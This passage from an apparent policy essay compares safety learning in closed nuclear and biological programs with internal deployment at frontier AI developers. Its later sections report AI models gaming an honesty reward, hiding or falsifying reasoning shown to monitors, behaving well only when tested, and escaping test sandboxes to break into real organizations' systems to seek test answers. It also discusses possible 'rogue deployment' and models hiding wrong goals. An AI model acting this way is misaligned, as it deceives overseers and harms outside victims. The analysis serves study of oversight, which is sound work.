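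DOE has also moved against the principle that employers should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), not just below the legal limit. This principle does apply at the weapons plants. *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended its use on January 9. A spokesperson replied a week later that DOE had not yet removed or changed any standards, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (2026). Both statements can be true, because Wright's memorandum approved a revision that officials still had to write. The board asked for the memorandum and the draft rule but had received neither by July.

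## What the cases show about the four conditions

Of the six cases, the reformed US weapons plants have the most mixed record, because DOE accepted an outside safety board but later began shutting it out. The other programs divide more clearly into good and poor learners. The table rates the cases on the four conditions, with little credit for powers that existed only on paper. It splits the submarine hull program at 1963, when the Thresher sank, and the weapons plants at 1988, when Congress created the board.

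| Program | Learning record | Internal safety authority | Candid reporting | Technical culture | Outside leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | Good | Partial: field staff can stop work, but the safety section has no veto | Present: ships report even minor departures from normal | Present: specialists review each decision and dissent in writing | Partial: the NRC reviews designs only when asked |
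| Submarine hulls before 1963 | Poor | Absent: no office had submarine safety as its only job | Absent: the shipyard did not pass on its failed tests | Partial: headquarters understood the hazard, but the yard kept poor records | Absent: few outsiders heard about earlier pipe failures |
| Submarine hulls since 1963 | Good, with a relapse by the 1980s | Partial: the safety office can block certification but answers to an admiral responsible for output | Present: by 2002 one yard had to warn others within 24 hours | Present: every critical part needs verifiable evidence | Partial: Congress held hearings, but the Navy certifies its own submarines |
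| Camp Detrick | Good | Partial: the safety director refused new hazardous work but belonged to the same laboratories | Partial: staff could report exposures without penalty, but some supervisors reported little | Present: staff re-enacted accidents and tested equipment | Absent: no outside agency could close the laboratories |
| Weapons plants before 1988 | Poor | Absent: a DOE official could order a shutdown only in extreme danger, and dropped his one known order | Partial: DuPont wrote many reports, but they stopped at the local office | Partial: DuPont had able physicists, but DOE could not check their work | Absent on reactor safety: DOE judged its own plants |
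| Soviet RBMK reactors before 1986 | Poor | Absent: the regulator belonged to the weapons ministry until 1984 | Partial: designers reported the flaw in the rods, but one ministry hid an accident from another | Partial: the institutes had excellent scientists, but operators did not know the dangers | Absent: even the Politburo had little control |
| Weapons plants since 1988 | Mixed | Partial: DOE added internal reviews, then canceled the directive requiring them | Partial: workers could go to the board, but DOE later restricted its access | Partial: the board kept pressing DOE to hire better experts | Partial: the board could demand an answer until it lost its quorum |

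Technical culture best separates the good learners from the poor ones. All three good learners had a strong one, and none of the poor learners did. Internal safety authority separates them almost as well. No program met its full definition, though, because everyone who could refuse work answered to someone responsible for output. Reporting separates them less well, since staff at Savannah River and the Soviet plants wrote many reports. Outside leverage separates them least well, because Camp Detrick learned without any.

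These ratings involve judgment. For example, a DOE official prepared and then dropped a shutdown order, which could count as partial authority. Hindsight can also affect the ratings, because it is easier to judge a program's culture weak when we know its reactor exploded. A close comparison of two similar programs is better evidence than a tally of ratings.

### Two reactor programs, one parent agency

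Naval Reactors and the Savannah River reactors come closest to a controlled comparison. The AEC, and later DOE, owned the Savannah River reactors and shared responsibility for Naval Reactors with the Navy. Both programs had reactors running by the mid-1950s, hired industrial companies to do much of the work, kept their designs secret and operated without a civilian license.

GAO audited both programs between 1988 and 1991, partly for the same House subcommittee chairman. After years of criticizing DOE's plants, GAO (1991) told Congress that it was "a pleasure to be here today to discuss a positive program in DOE". The programs shared a parent agency, an era and legal secrecy, so none of these can explain the difference between them.

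Staff expertise is the clearest difference. In *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities*, Crawford (1996), a member of DOE's outside safety board, traced DOE's shortage of experts to the AEC's first years. The AEC kept a very small headquarters and left technical work to laboratories and contractors, while its own field offices mostly handled contracts, budgets and administration. Supporters of this arrangement argued that government reviewers would stifle initiative and be less able than the people they questioned. Crawford replied that the government had to be a "demanding customer" that could argue with its contractors as a technical equal.

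In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn calls the Navy program's approach "technical direction" and DOE's "management oversight". At Savannah River, a manager exercising oversight could ask whether DuPont had explained the failed start-up of P-reactor, which it had, while an engineer giving technical direction would have asked to see the calculation. According to Peach, DOE approved the restart without even talking to the physicist who had done the calculation.

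Naval Reactors worked hard to find and keep engineers who could ask such questions. Krahn describes three largely technical interviews, in which a candidate might have to solve a calculus problem, followed by a final one with the admiral. The Navy normally moved officers to a new job every three or four years, and Rickover thought that was too little time to master nuclear work. He won extensions for his staff, but staying ruined their chances of promotion, so some resigned from the Navy and kept working for him as civilians.

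DOE found it hard even to measure its shortage. In June 1993 the safety board asked DOE to compare the requirements of each technical safety job with the qualifications of the person doing it. According to Crawford, DOE was only starting these comparisons three years later.

Crawford and Krahn were not neutral. Krahn had been an engineer at Naval Reactors, and both men worked for a board that had for years been telling DOE to hire better experts. But the best evidence about P-reactor comes from the head of DOE's local safety branch, who admitted to GAO that his staff could not verify DuPont's analysis.

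The programs also had very different thresholds for reporting problems. Naval Reactors' land-based reactors each produced nearly one report a week, some of them about blown fuses. At Savannah River, a $4 reactivity error in predicting when a reactor would become critical did not prompt a report to DOE. DOE told DuPont only after the reactor had shut down that its threshold for reporting odd events was too high.

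Naval Reactors observed reactor operations directly as well as using reports. According to GAO, Naval Reactors field staff at Knolls watched two reactors each week for three hours, sometimes unannounced, and once a quarter for 36 consecutive hours. By contrast, no DOE official was in the control room when P-reactor started up after its unusually long shutdown.

Pressure for output probably contributed too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Savannah River was the only source of new tritium, so closing a reactor there threatened the national supply. Even after the reforms had begun, the energy secretary considered restarting the reactors a top priority (GAO 1990). The Navy, by contrast, had more than 100 reactors and could keep one ship in port. But the director of Naval Reactors also had to deliver working reactors during the Cold War.

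Naval reactors were also smaller and built to survive combat, which gave their operators more room for error, but a reactor's size does not explain why nobody checked a calculation.

In 1996 Crawford saw little evidence that the Department of Energy had studied Naval Reactors for lessons. The department has since shown more interest. It reports that reviewers who examined how nine contractors handled nearly 4,000 safety issues between 2019 and 2023 met with the naval program to compare methods.

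### Three ways to refuse work

The programs that learned well assigned the power to refuse in different ways. Naval Reactors required every affected specialist to agree in writing. SUBSAFE, the hull-safety program, eventually gave a separate office the power to withhold certification. At Camp Detrick, one safety director refused new hazardous projects.

Under all three arrangements, work could not go ahead until someone agreed to it, whereas at Savannah River it went ahead unless the assistant secretary for safety found a "clear and present danger".

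The program also expected engineers to refuse approval as an ordinary part of the job. If an engineer declined to approve a pump seal, its designer could return the next day with a better one. A power reserved for emergencies is much harder to use, because using it means telling colleagues that they are putting lives at risk.

The people who refused usually understood the work well enough to say what would change their minds, such as another test or a better cabinet. DOE's safety branch could not have done the same for DuPont. It might still have objected to the restart, but it would have struggled to defend the objection against DuPont's physicists.

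None of the programs that learned well had a safety authority fully independent of output, so strict independence seems to have mattered less than the original definition of internal safety authority assumes. It may still help. SUBSAFE's standards slipped in the years before it had a separate office, and Camp Detrick's safety director tolerated risks in existing work that he would have refused in a new project.

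### Other explanations

People may be more careful when they are the first to get hurt, but that does not guarantee safety. NASA (2003) notes that submarine crews live with their reactors for two or three years at a time, and Camp Detrick's scientists breathed the air in their own laboratories. But the plutonium workers at Rocky Flats and the operators at Chernobyl were also closest to the danger. It may matter more whether decision-makers share the risk, as Naval Reactors' director does when he sails on a ship's first sea trials. Even that is not enough, because some supervisors at Camp Detrick resisted rules that protected them as well as their staff.

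Quick feedback is a better explanation. Fast, visible harm seems to make learning easier, though it doesn't guarantee it. Infections at Camp Detrick appeared within weeks and were frequent enough to compare between buildings. Naval Reactors' worst documented lapse at its laboratories involved asbestos, which can take decades to cause disease. But the program had no reactor accidents, so it learned from small faults instead. Rocky Flats got very clear feedback from its 1957 fire and still kept plutonium among combustible materials.

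The good learners did not have simpler or more stable technology. Naval Reactors had developed 27 plant designs by 2003, while Savannah River had five production reactors from the same era and the Soviet plants shared one basic type. Standard designs can make a lesson easier to transfer, but they also spread a flaw to every site. Stable relationships with contractors don't explain the difference either, because Westinghouse had run Bettis since the naval program began and DuPont had run Savannah River since the early 1950s.

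A lack of money explains some failures but not the most revealing ones. The weapons plants needed billions of dollars of repairs, and Camp Detrick could have protected its staff sooner with more engineers. But checking a start-up calculation or telling RBMK operators to keep the control rods partly inserted would have cost little. Camp Detrick also learned a great deal while its safety division was understaffed.

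Long leadership is harder to dismiss. Rickover ran Naval Reactors for 34 years, and Wedum was Camp Detrick's safety director from soon after the war until the weapons program ended in 1969. A long-serving leader remembers old accidents and will still be there to answer for shortcuts. But by Gorbachev's account, a Soviet deputy minister had been insisting for 30 years that his reactors were safe. SUBSAFE had no founder who stayed for decades, and Naval Reactors reported no reactor accidents in the two decades after Rickover left. A determined founder may be important for building such a program but less important for keeping it going.

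The programs that learned well may also have believed that one accident would end their mission. The Navy's nuclear ships enter harbors near large cities, so an accident could have turned the public against them. Camp Detrick feared that an outbreak would reveal its existence. Yet Savannah River had the same reason to be careful, since the P-reactor episode helped keep all its reactors closed for years. Its managers seem to have worried more about losing tritium by stopping than about what an accident would do to production.

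### Secrecy and candor

Shlyakhter and Wilson give the most direct argument that secrecy causes accidents. They argue that secrecy keeps people from learning about others' mistakes and lets officials hide their own incompetence. Officials who say that the public would not understand something often don't understand it themselves. After Chernobyl, Soviet scientists presented a report on the accident in Vienna, but their government classified it at home, so Americans could learn more about the accident than Soviet citizens could.

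Crawford made a related argument about the American plants. The plants' defenders cited a good overall safety record, but the public had heard little about serious fires and other problems. He speculated that a full public examination of those accidents might have changed the weapons program.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar problem in a much more open organization, which complicates this argument. She concluded that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger resulted from mistake, not misconduct. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's divisions, specialties and paperwork keep people from understanding what others know, even if nobody intends to hide anything. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for specialists in patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among silos and a tendency toward secrecy within them.

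DuPont's reports of its worst incidents at Savannah River reached DOE's local office but not headquarters, which fits structural secrecy better than a cover-up. NNSA (2004), the weapons agency, reviewed the findings on the loss of the shuttle Columbia and saw similar problems in its own organization. It warned that technical ability can erode when an agency cuts staff, outsources work or lets its safety specialists lose standing.

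Leningrad was different, because the plant's director deliberately kept another ministry's engineers from reading the log. Classification can make structural secrecy worse by giving people a legal reason to keep information within their own division. Removing classification would help outsiders, but it would not ensure that the right engineer inside the program read the report.

The opposing argument is that confidentiality can make people more candid. Someone who has made a mistake is more likely to report it if the report can't lead to punishment, bad publicity or a lawsuit. The aviation reporting system works on this principle. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* offers some theoretical support by questioning whether threatening punishment is a good way to control organizations. Punishment deters people who weigh the consequences of breaking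 a rule. It does much less to stop people whose workplace has taught them that a dangerous practice is normal, and it gives them a reason to keep quiet afterward.

If this argument applied to official secrecy, staff at the weapons plants should have been unusually candid, because journalists could not read most of their reports and the government protected contractors from the cost of a nuclear accident. DuPont's staff wrote frankly about some incidents, but local officials may have kept quiet partly to avoid blame. Secrecy protected them from outsiders but not from the people inside the program who could damage their careers.

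Camp Detrick and the Portsmouth shipyard gave people who reported events more direct protection by limiting when managers could punish them. Neither policy required the events to stay secret, and Camp Detrick published some of its experiments on how infections happened.

After Chernobyl's 1982 accident, the Soviet government punished the plant's managers and hid the event from the public. This gave staff a reason to conceal mistakes and kept outsiders from learning from them.

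The two arguments are compatible if a program both protects the person who reports a mistake and shares what happened. Lawsuits are a harder case because fear of them can discourage reports, but DiNunno (2001), in *Ideas for Improving the Department of Energy's Safety Management of Nuclear Facilities*, describes how they also opened DOE's weapons sites to state and federal environmental inspectors. Shielding an individual report from a court is therefore much safer than shielding the whole program.

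### How far to trust the comparison

Six cases are too few to separate the four conditions from six rival explanations, especially since two involve submarines and two involve the same weapons plants. These programs also drew attention because they turned out notably well or badly. The sample may have missed programs that would weaken the pattern, such as one with an excellent technical culture that still had a disaster, or a careless one that improved anyway.

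Naval Reactors has the best record but also some of the strictest secrecy, which makes that record harder to check. Other parts of DOE have looked safe until someone checked. Congress originally left the Pantex warhead plant outside the safety board's authority because it seemed relatively safe. GAO's *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991) then found the same kinds of problems as at other DOE plants, and one of the highest rates of injury and illness in the weapons complex.

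A rough calculation suggests that the case for Naval Reactors having been safer than Savannah River depends heavily on trusting the Navy. Savannah River melted fuel at least once in a little over 130 reactor-years. At that rate, Naval Reactors would have had about 42 such accidents in 5,400 reactor-years, so its record would still be much better even if it had hidden several. But GAO independently checked only the land-based reactors, which had run for 247 reactor-years. At Savannah River's rate, they would have had about two accidents, and the chance of having none by luck was roughly 15 percent. Those reactors were also smaller and seldom ran at full power.

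The comparison also can't settle an older dispute between normal accident theory, which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and high-reliability theory, which studies organizations that seem to avoid them. A long run without a disaster is compatible with both. In *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (2004), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the outside safety board, used academic research on hazardous organizations to suggest ways for DOE to organize itself more safely.

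The conclusion that a closed program can learn well is fairly secure because one genuine example is enough to support it. If Naval Reactors turned out to have hidden serious accidents, Camp Detrick would still be a good example, and its reports on infections in each building are now public.

The best-supported lesson is that a report must reach someone who understands it and can act on it. The support comes from documents that show where each warning stopped, not from a count of good and bad programs. The Thresher's test results stayed at the shipyard, DuPont's list of incidents stayed near Savannah River, and the measurements of the RBMK rods reached the designers but did not lead to a new design.

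The evidence for making people show that work is safe before they begin is reasonable but weaker. Submarine losses fell sharply after the Navy adopted this rule for hulls, but the Navy also changed the equipment and inspected the shipyards more closely. The six cases don't show that a safety officer must be completely independent of output, or that such independence would do harm.

Outside leverage may matter most for a program that is already learning badly. The Navy noticed SUBSAFE's relapse in the 1980s on its own, but the worst failures usually led to major change only after deaths or outside pressure. Outsiders also need more than an advisory role. DiNunno describes a panel of mostly outside experts that warned the AEC in 1948 about dangerous waste and scattered responsibility for safety. The AEC made minor adjustments, and Congress did not create an independent safety board for another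 40 years.

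## How closed AI development resembles and differs from the earlier programs

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, choose to keep their programs partly closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish a lot about the models they sell, but outsiders usually learn much less about a newer model while only the company's staff can use it.

### Using a model before releasing it

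Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without releasing it. For example, an engineer might use an unreleased model to write the code for training the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this common definition leaves out public models that also do sensitive work inside the company. That omission matters for risk, but unreleased models are the bigger problem for safety learning because most outsiders can't test them.

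OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Companies spend some of this time on safety tests, so a delay is not a bad sign in itself. But a model that can do AI research also reduces a company's need for its scarcest labor, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on this in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release.

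In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff "heavily used", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company had no plans to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on 449 real research and engineering problems from inside Anthropic, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the company's released flagship, according to 吕's *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026). Anthropic thought a system that could replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent.

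Over a longer period, the lead of Anthropic's internal models over its public ones appears modest. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on an index that combines many tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates that its models had been improving on that index by about 15.5 points a year at first and 28.8 more recently. A 5-point lead therefore equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate or two at the more recent one.

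The gap may have widened since. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills also reports that some people at the companies wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

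### The feedback a company loses

After a release, customers complain about strange behavior, independent researchers run their own tests, and competitors study how the model works. A company that keeps a model to itself loses most of this outside scrutiny.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much outside review can matter. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that this model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's original evidence. Evidence that appeared after the release, including METR's own tests, supported Anthropic's conclusion by showing that the model could not do research in key areas.

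Companies also have less reason to make an internal model safe than a public one. Stix and colleagues point out that safety work on a public model protects the company's reputation and makes the product more useful to customers. Internally, researchers sometimes use versions that never refuse a request, and companies may be under pressure to loosen safeguards that get in the way of research.

吕 reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic meant only for internal use accidentally switched off a filter against dangerous biological information. This affected about 50,000 outside contractors and 133 million exchanges with the model. The failure went unnoticed for almost a year, and the setting had also switched off the logs that would normally have revealed it. A later review found no evidence of misuse. On a public model, someone testing the filter would probably have noticed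 the problem sooner.

### When models help build their successors

Lost feedback would matter more if AI made AI research much faster. Suppose a company releases each model six months after its staff start using it. If each new generation also takes six months to build, outsiders are one generation behind. If AI cuts the development time to six weeks, the same delay puts them four generations behind.

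Each generation of models may also help make the next. If a model writes training data with a subtle flaw, its successor could learn the flaw and pass it on before any outsider has tested the first model. The RBMK designers also repeated a dangerous control rod design in one reactor after another, but the flaw spread more slowly because each reactor took years to build.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study in which METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI help. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and it was less sure about messier real-world work.

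A doubling is also the point at which Anthropic thinks AI's contribution to its own research may become dangerous. In August the company said, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

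Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that companies should not use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a waiting period but not a compulsory release. Patel argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring to catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, it can't trust the same monitoring to catch the model sabotaging its successor. The argument is persuasive about models that misbehave on their own but weaker about people who misuse them, because a company can choose its staff but not the public.

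### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the broader case in 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030.
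2. The company will keep it secret for months by default. Kokotajlo guessed that new abilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expected leaders to extend this because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a shutdown.
3. Meanwhile, the company will use the system to build more powerful ones.
4. Only a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether these systems are trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
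5. Nobody has "laws of cognition" that predict what goals a model will acquire in training, and researchers can't reliably measure them afterward. In a rushed project, some models will probably acquire the wrong goals and try to hide it.
6. The group will therefore most likely end up trusting superhuman systems that it shouldn't trust. If the systems do turn out to be obedient, the same few people will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

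The second premise has proved partly right. Companies use models for months before release, but Anthropic's average lead in 2026 was nearer the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, and the company disclosed that Model 2 existed. The third premise already describes current practice, though with systems short of AGI.

The historical cases complicate the fourth premise. Naval Reactors left its decisions to a few hundred engineers and one admiral, and it has an excellent record. A small group can judge a hazard well if it can check the answer. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise. He recalls that Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before concluding that it would not. He expects an AGI project to have equally serious arguments, with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

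He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, post a written argument for why those models are safe, and let employees criticize that argument publicly. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. The company would still make the final decision, but far more people would be looking for mistakes.

### Who the secret is kept from

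The main objection to openness is that it helps competitors and thieves. In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader argued that even test scores and employees' descriptions would help rivals choose which research to pursue and raise money. Rivals could also train their own models on the model's answers. Others replied that companies could monitor 10,000 researchers closely and limit how much each used the model. The commenters disagreed about whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety.

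Kokotajlo once believed openness would speed up the race, but came to think rivals were already going as fast as they could. He also expects foreign governments to learn the secrets by spying. The Manhattan Project was better at hiding its work from Congress than from the Soviet Union.

Theft is a more serious concern, because anyone who copies a model's files can run it without the company's safeguards. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that this danger begins when the company trains the model, even if the company never releases it. Keeping quiet about a model's abilities may make it a less obvious target, but the files still need protection.

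A program can also keep secrets from competitors while sharing them with overseers, as it did when GAO had access to Naval Reactors' classified files. METR has begun to play a similar role in AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

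This arrangement protects secrets but limits what the public can learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the missing material, but other scientists can't check its reasoning. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. And the arrangement involves only a handful of reviewers, far fewer than the 10,000 Kokotajlo wanted.

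### How other industries treat unreleased products

Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in US rules on dangerous products that a company has not yet sold. A laboratory must register with the government before it can possess certain pathogens, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. A company must send the Environmental Protection Agency earlier toxicity results to get an experimental permit for testing a new pesticide.

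The rules for new chemicals become stricter as more people are exposed. A manufacturer making small amounts for research must assess the health risks and warn anyone who might come into contact with the chemical. To test it on a limited market, the manufacturer must persuade the agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and number of people involved. An AI equivalent might allow a few researchers to study a new model in isolation but require much more evidence before thousands of employees could use it.

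By design, the study focused on industries where regulators already oversee products before sale, so it shows that such rules are feasible, but not that they are common or that they prevent accidents. AI researchers are also still working out what to measure, whereas toxicologists have established ways to measure a dose.

### Why AI developers may find it harder to learn

The lack of a settled theory is probably AI developers' biggest disadvantage. In 1988 a physicist needed only hours to explain half of the missing reactivity at Savannah River's P-reactor. Developers have no comparable calculation to explain why a model lied. Camp Detrick, whose staff had to trace infections by experiment, is a closer parallel. AI developers can also experiment, and they can rerun the same model thousands of times, whereas Wedum could not repeat an employee's infection.

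Unlike bacteria near an air sampler, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for human monitors. AI developers would find it hard to copy SUBSAFE's reliance on objective evidence if the model under inspection could influence that evidence.

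AI also changes in months, while Naval Reactors' engineers could study one design for decades. Camp Detrick banned pipetting by mouth seven years after a Navy laboratory did. If an AI developer took that long to adopt a rule, its staff would long since have stopped using the model that prompted it. The one advantage of this speed is that a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, while the Navy had to fix its submarines one by one.

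Commercial rivalry mostly makes learning harder. A company that pauses to investigate a strange result may lose its lead, much as Savannah River's managers feared losing tritium production. The company also has a reason to withhold a useful safety lesson if explaining it would reveal how it trains its models. The Soviet ministries weren't competing for customers, but they still failed to share what they knew about the Leningrad accident.

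Unlike a submarine's crew, an AI developer's staff may be in no more danger from a mistake than anyone else. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked outside organizations during tests, and SiliconANGLE reports that one of them was unreleased. Shared danger did not guarantee safety in the historical programs, so its absence may not matter much. Outside victims can also complain if they find out what happened.

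### Why they may find it easier

AI secrets don't last long. Competitors work out what a leading company has done and copy it, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Independent scientists can therefore often study a similar ability in an open model within months, though that model may not have the same flaws as the closed one.

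People at AI companies also talk more freely than staff at the weapons plants could. They change employers, boast about results and speak to journalists, as Mills's two dozen sources did. This advantage could shrink if companies divide their staff into smaller compartments, as Kokotajlo expects.

Hundreds of millions of people use earlier public models, which gives developers far more experience with ordinary faults than any of the historical programs had. Anthropic relies partly on this kind of experience when it argues that its newer models are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws. The argument is strongest when a new model closely resembles the old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and it thinks a model with the wrong goals is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through public use.

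## Safety authority, expertise and incident reporting inside AI developers

If a dangerous flaw first appears in a model that only staff can use, someone on the staff has to notice it and someone has to stop the work. Most leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which state when they would stop, which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. In 2026, models under test attacked real organizations, which made it clearer how well developers notice problems.

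### When developers have promised to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had set conditions for halting both a model's development and its release. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had set conditions only for halting release, and its framework described procedures that the company "may utilize". The comparison has no separate category for halting internal use, which falls somewhere between development and release.

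Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before release, but during development it needs only suitable security controls. At the "Critical" level, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Like SUBSAFE, the framework puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but only after tests show that a model has crossed a threshold; until then, work continues by default.

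The frameworks also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind's included misalignment, meaning that a model does not reliably act as its developers intend, and xAI's included loss of control. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that misbehaved without anyone misusing it might not have crossed any of Meta's thresholds.

Developers can also rewrite these policies. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its core safety commitments, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to a news summary by TBPN Digest (2026). NNSA's safety reviews had a similar weakness, because the agency could cancel the directive that required them.

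### Who makes the decision

Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible threats, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, but the board of directors can reverse it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board before a release. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the responsible scaling officer. Google DeepMind had internal councils review its response when a model approached a dangerous capability.

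None of these arrangements is internal safety authority in the strict sense, because the people who make the final decisions are also responsible for building and selling models. The historical programs that learned well did not fully meet that definition either. OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, like the safety section at Naval Reactors. Kaplan's two roles resemble Rickover's, which also made one technical expert responsible for both safety and results.

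Naval Reactors required written concurrence from its specialists, while major decisions at AI developers depend more on a few executives, whose companies are racing each other. The developers also have no close equivalent of SUBSAFE's separate safety office.

### Stops on record

The power to stop work means more if someone has used it, and Anthropic has published several examples of its use. Most involve reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks in automated exercises called environments, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If an environment is flawed, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

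In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). At Savannah River, by contrast, operators kept withdrawing control rods after the reactor failed to behave as predicted.

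A longer stop followed in April. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. The company froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system for checking them. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments, and each repaired one needed a new certification before the company could train on it again. SUBSAFE's re-entry control similarly requires new evidence whenever someone opens a certified system.

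That month Anthropic's security team also led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, which took priority over research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

These stops were real and required sacrifices, but Anthropic does not say who ordered the training freeze or whether anyone opposed it. A safety specialist may have had to overrule someone with a deadline, or everyone may have agreed. The company also does not attribute any of the stops to a threshold in its framework. Staff acted because they had seen strange behavior or could no longer keep up with their checks, so the framework may have mattered less than the people watching the training.

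OpenAI has also held back some work. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, slowing other releases or pausing some training, but that "neither is stopping".

### Tests that reached real victims

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. They often turn off the safeguards included in the customer version to see what the model can do without them. The tests are safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers.

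On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from one of these test environments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days an OpenAI agent broke into computers belonging to others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for answers to the test.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. On July 27 the company notified the victims it could reach, and on July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

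The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected without either company knowing. Anthropic detected the earliest of the three incidents about three months after it happened in April, and published less than a week after detecting it.

The first search also missed a case, which Anthropic discovered while preparing for an outside review. In August, as it gathered transcripts for METR to review, the company found more test runs with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported on September 9 that it had then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

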